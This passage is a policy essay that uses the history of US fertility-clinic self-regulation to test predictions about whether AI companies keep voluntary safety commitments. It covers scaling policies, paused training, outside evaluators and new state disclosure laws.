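These approaches can coexist, and a government could try the narrow use licence first at little risk. It might start by licensing medication tools in a dozen hospitals, compare those hospitals for a year with others using the same tools without a licence, and drop the scheme if the extra paperwork didn't help find any problems.

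## What does the US fertility record predict about voluntary AI safety frameworks?

The US fertility record suggests that AI companies will keep undemanding safety promises and loosen those that restrict their business. The evidence so far mostly fits this prediction. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause if they could not make a model safe, although at least one, Anthropic, kept the safeguards it had already built. But OpenAI paused some of its training that August at real cost, and the US government has intervened in AI much faster than it did in fertility medicine.

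### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, and publish what their models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no way of monitoring these promises.

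Sixteen companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Neither government can punish a company that breaks this promise.

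Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic's framework consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. The company itself judges whether it has followed these rules, and it can change them.

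Voluntary AI safety frameworks are weaker than self-regulation in US fertility medicine. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine sets one limit on embryo transfers for every clinic, and the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology can expel a clinic that persistently ignores it. Under a voluntary AI safety framework, each developer sets its own limits and checks its own compliance.

### Four predictions that could fail

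| Prediction | Basis in US fertility medicine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep promises that are cheap and have visible results | Clinics now mostly transfer one embryo at a time | Companies break cheap, visible promises or keep costly, hidden ones |
| Companies loosen promises that stop them selling what customers want | Most clinics came to offer sex selection | Companies keep such promises and lose money |
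| Newcomers outside the established group ignore the promises | Testing companies sell polygenic scores against ASRM's advice | Newcomers do about as well as established companies |
| The law first requires disclosure and leaves use alone | The 1992 Act makes clinics report success rates | Early laws or official orders block models or ban uses |

Most of the AI evidence is older than these predictions, so a good fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would be.

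### Do companies keep the cheap promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the 16 companies' promises to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

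At first sight the details support the prediction. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is also good marketing. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes add up to the lower figure.)

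However, the method almost guarantees this pattern. A company got a point only if it had published evidence, so a promise kept in private scored the same as a broken one. A company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. The study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, and it can't show what they would have done if they hadn't signed.

One result counts against the prediction. Companies scored an average of 34% on the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, and eight scored zero, even though these rewards cost little for companies of this size and work only if people know about them.

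The Seoul promise is a better test, because a promise to publish a document is about as easy to keep and to check as a promise can be. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of it. By late that year eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists the 12 companies that had published one. They include Meta and xAI, both of which The Midas Project had criticised, so public pressure may have worked slowly on some companies.

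An earlier promise required more of the companies and was harder for outsiders to check. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK government's testing institute examine models before release. By late April 2024, three had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Making failures visible seems to help only when somebody acts on them. A clinic with too many twins risks an audit by SART, or even expulsion. But a developer that signed the Seoul commitments and then published no safety framework had already received the good publicity, and seems to have lost little afterwards.

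Published grades have not yet had much effect either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. No company scored above C+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, Meta improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. (OpenAI is one of the four, though its new grade is C in the scorecard and C+ in the text.) The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a company can fairly dispute its grade. A count of twin births is much harder to dispute, but nobody publishes a similar count of the harm each AI developer causes.

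### Promises that hold back the business

Anthropic described its original framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. The company removed that language in a February 2026 rewrite. To explain the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

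The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also wait if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. If its competitors are close behind and careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The temptation to release an unsafe model would probably be greatest in that situation.

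The change may be smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version on, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and would rather it admit this than make a promise it wouldn't keep. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. If so, some staff thought the promise was firmer than the text made it.

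Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, including the filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. It says it introduced these at reasonable cost. It dropped commitments that might have weakened its competitive position. Fertility clinics similarly accepted single-embryo transfers but went on selling sex selection.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Clinics had no such argument for offering sex selection, since they could hardly claim that refusing would endanger anyone. Anthropic's argument may be right, but it also favours the company's commercial interest, so the company's behaviour can't show whether it was motivated by the argument or the interest.

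The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. One of its reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also stopped treating persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds, as a main category of risk. This was less clearly a retreat, because a researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its rules on how people use its models.

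Many of these promises are hard to break because their wording is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what the documents commit a company to, not whether it complies, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which lets them carry on without breaking their word, and it is often unclear who has the final say.

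Military work is a clearer test of whether companies give up restrictions when a customer wants to pay. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. This resembles what happened with sex selection. But Anthropic then refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and kept these narrower restrictions even though it lost the contract.

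Even the narrower restriction is hard for anyone to verify. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

### Restraint that cost something

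OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best evidence against the view that companies give up restraint when it becomes expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and paused again in September. It said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

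OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report on its risks.

It is less clear that OpenAI acted because of its written framework. The company acted after a security incident involving another firm, when continuing as before could also have damaged its business. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, because much of the document dated from 2023. But the framework did play a part, since OpenAI monitored its Astra model more strictly once it judged that the model might have crossed the framework's threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

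The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. This was a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can remove filters that a developer adds after training. But neither the loss of capability nor the gain in safety was large. By early December the model led the open-weight models on a prominent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). It is also still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

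Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

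This is a real improvement, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found in July that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The comparison with bank examiners is generous, however, because a bank can't choose its examiners or agree with them what they may look at. METR is more like an auditor invited by the company. The arrangement matters for the predictions because it could make hidden promises visible. If METR reports that Anthropic has broken one and Anthropic then changes its conduct, that would be good evidence that publication works. If Anthropic rewrites the promise instead, the sex selection precedent will look more relevant.

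### Do newcomers ignore the rules?

Membership of an industry association seems to matter more than a company's age. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple and Adobe, among the oldest companies, scored 13% and 37%, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, scored 80%.

The gap resembles the one between SART's members and other clinics, and is just as hard to interpret, because careful companies may be more likely to join. Wang and colleagues add that some promises fit some signatories badly, since a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few of its own to protect from theft.

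Evidence from outside the White House group is mixed. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai have no published framework, although Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. xAI has one, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. Moonshot was not one of the three Chinese signatories in Seoul, but it limited its model's hacking ability.

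The comparison with companies that sell polygenic scores is therefore only partly right. No regulator asks those companies what their scores are for, whereas Chinese AI developers, though also outside the American group, answer to their own government. The institute's report says the ratings of the Chinese companies without a framework largely reflect Chinese regulation, and criticises Z.ai and others for simply deferring to the state.

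### From promises to state laws

Congress passed its law on fertility clinics in 1992, 14 years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three years after the release of ChatGPT. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

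These laws fit the prediction well because they mainly require disclosure. None of them lists permitted uses or makes developers get permission before releasing a model.

The California and New York laws are tougher than the 1992 Act, though. The Act's only penalty is to name clinics that don't report. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York can also fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

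The 1992 Act has the advantage of producing comparable results. A patient can look up two clinics and see which has more live births, while two AI frameworks may define risk differently and set different thresholds. Incident reports could eventually make similar comparisons possible for AI if states publish them in a consistent form.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's law and the EU AI Act, while the company's older voluntary framework continues alongside it. Anthropic says it keeps its voluntary policy separate so that it can stay focused on catastrophic risks. That explanation is reasonable, but the separation may also mean that companies can't be fined for breaking their most ambitious promises. If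 the prediction about costly promises is right, companies will keep the legal documents cautious and leave their bolder goals in the voluntary ones.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also be able to act on the voluntary promises. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). As with the advertising of polygenic tests, this power works best against definite claims, so a company that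 only said it "may consider" something would be difficult to pursue.

One federal intervention contradicts the prediction. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department used export controls, so it needed no new AI law. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The regulation of embryo selection includes no similar intervention, and the closest case is Congress's block on embryo editing.

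### How AI developers differ from fertility clinics

The United States has hundreds of fertility clinics, while only a dozen or so companies worldwide have published AI safety frameworks. A small group is easier to watch, and METR can place people inside two of the most important companies. But a high average rate of compliance offers much less protection in AI than in fertility treatment. If nine in ten clinics limit embryo transfers, patients avoid most of the preventable twins and triplets, whereas one careless developer with a dangerous model could cause a disaster even if the other eight are careful.

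AI also differs from fertility treatment in who bears the harm. When a clinic transfers too many embryos, the patient and her babies face most of the danger, so a well-informed patient has a reason to choose a careful clinic. A business that buys access to an AI model has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a cyberattack, so customers are likely to put less pressure on AI developers than patients put on clinics. But those strangers can vote, which may help explain why states have moved faster on AI.

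National security concerns can lead a government to restrict an AI model or to demand fewer limits on its use. The government that suspended Fable 5 had earlier demanded unrestricted military use of an Anthropic model. Fertility clinics have never had a customer that could also shut down their product, so their record is little help in predicting whether the government's role as customer or as regulator will matter more.

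AI also changes much faster. ASRM took about 12 years to go from its first transfer limits to recommending a single embryo for younger women with good prospects. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of those revisions were minor clarifications, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless. But Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily tell an adjustment from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them, which Anthropic does publish.

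The transfer limits became easier for clinics to follow as IVF improved. AI safeguards may also become cheaper, and OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost could fall. But each more capable model may need new safeguards before developers have made the old ones cheap. The fertility record will have been a poor guide if companies weaken their promises even as those promises become easier to keep.
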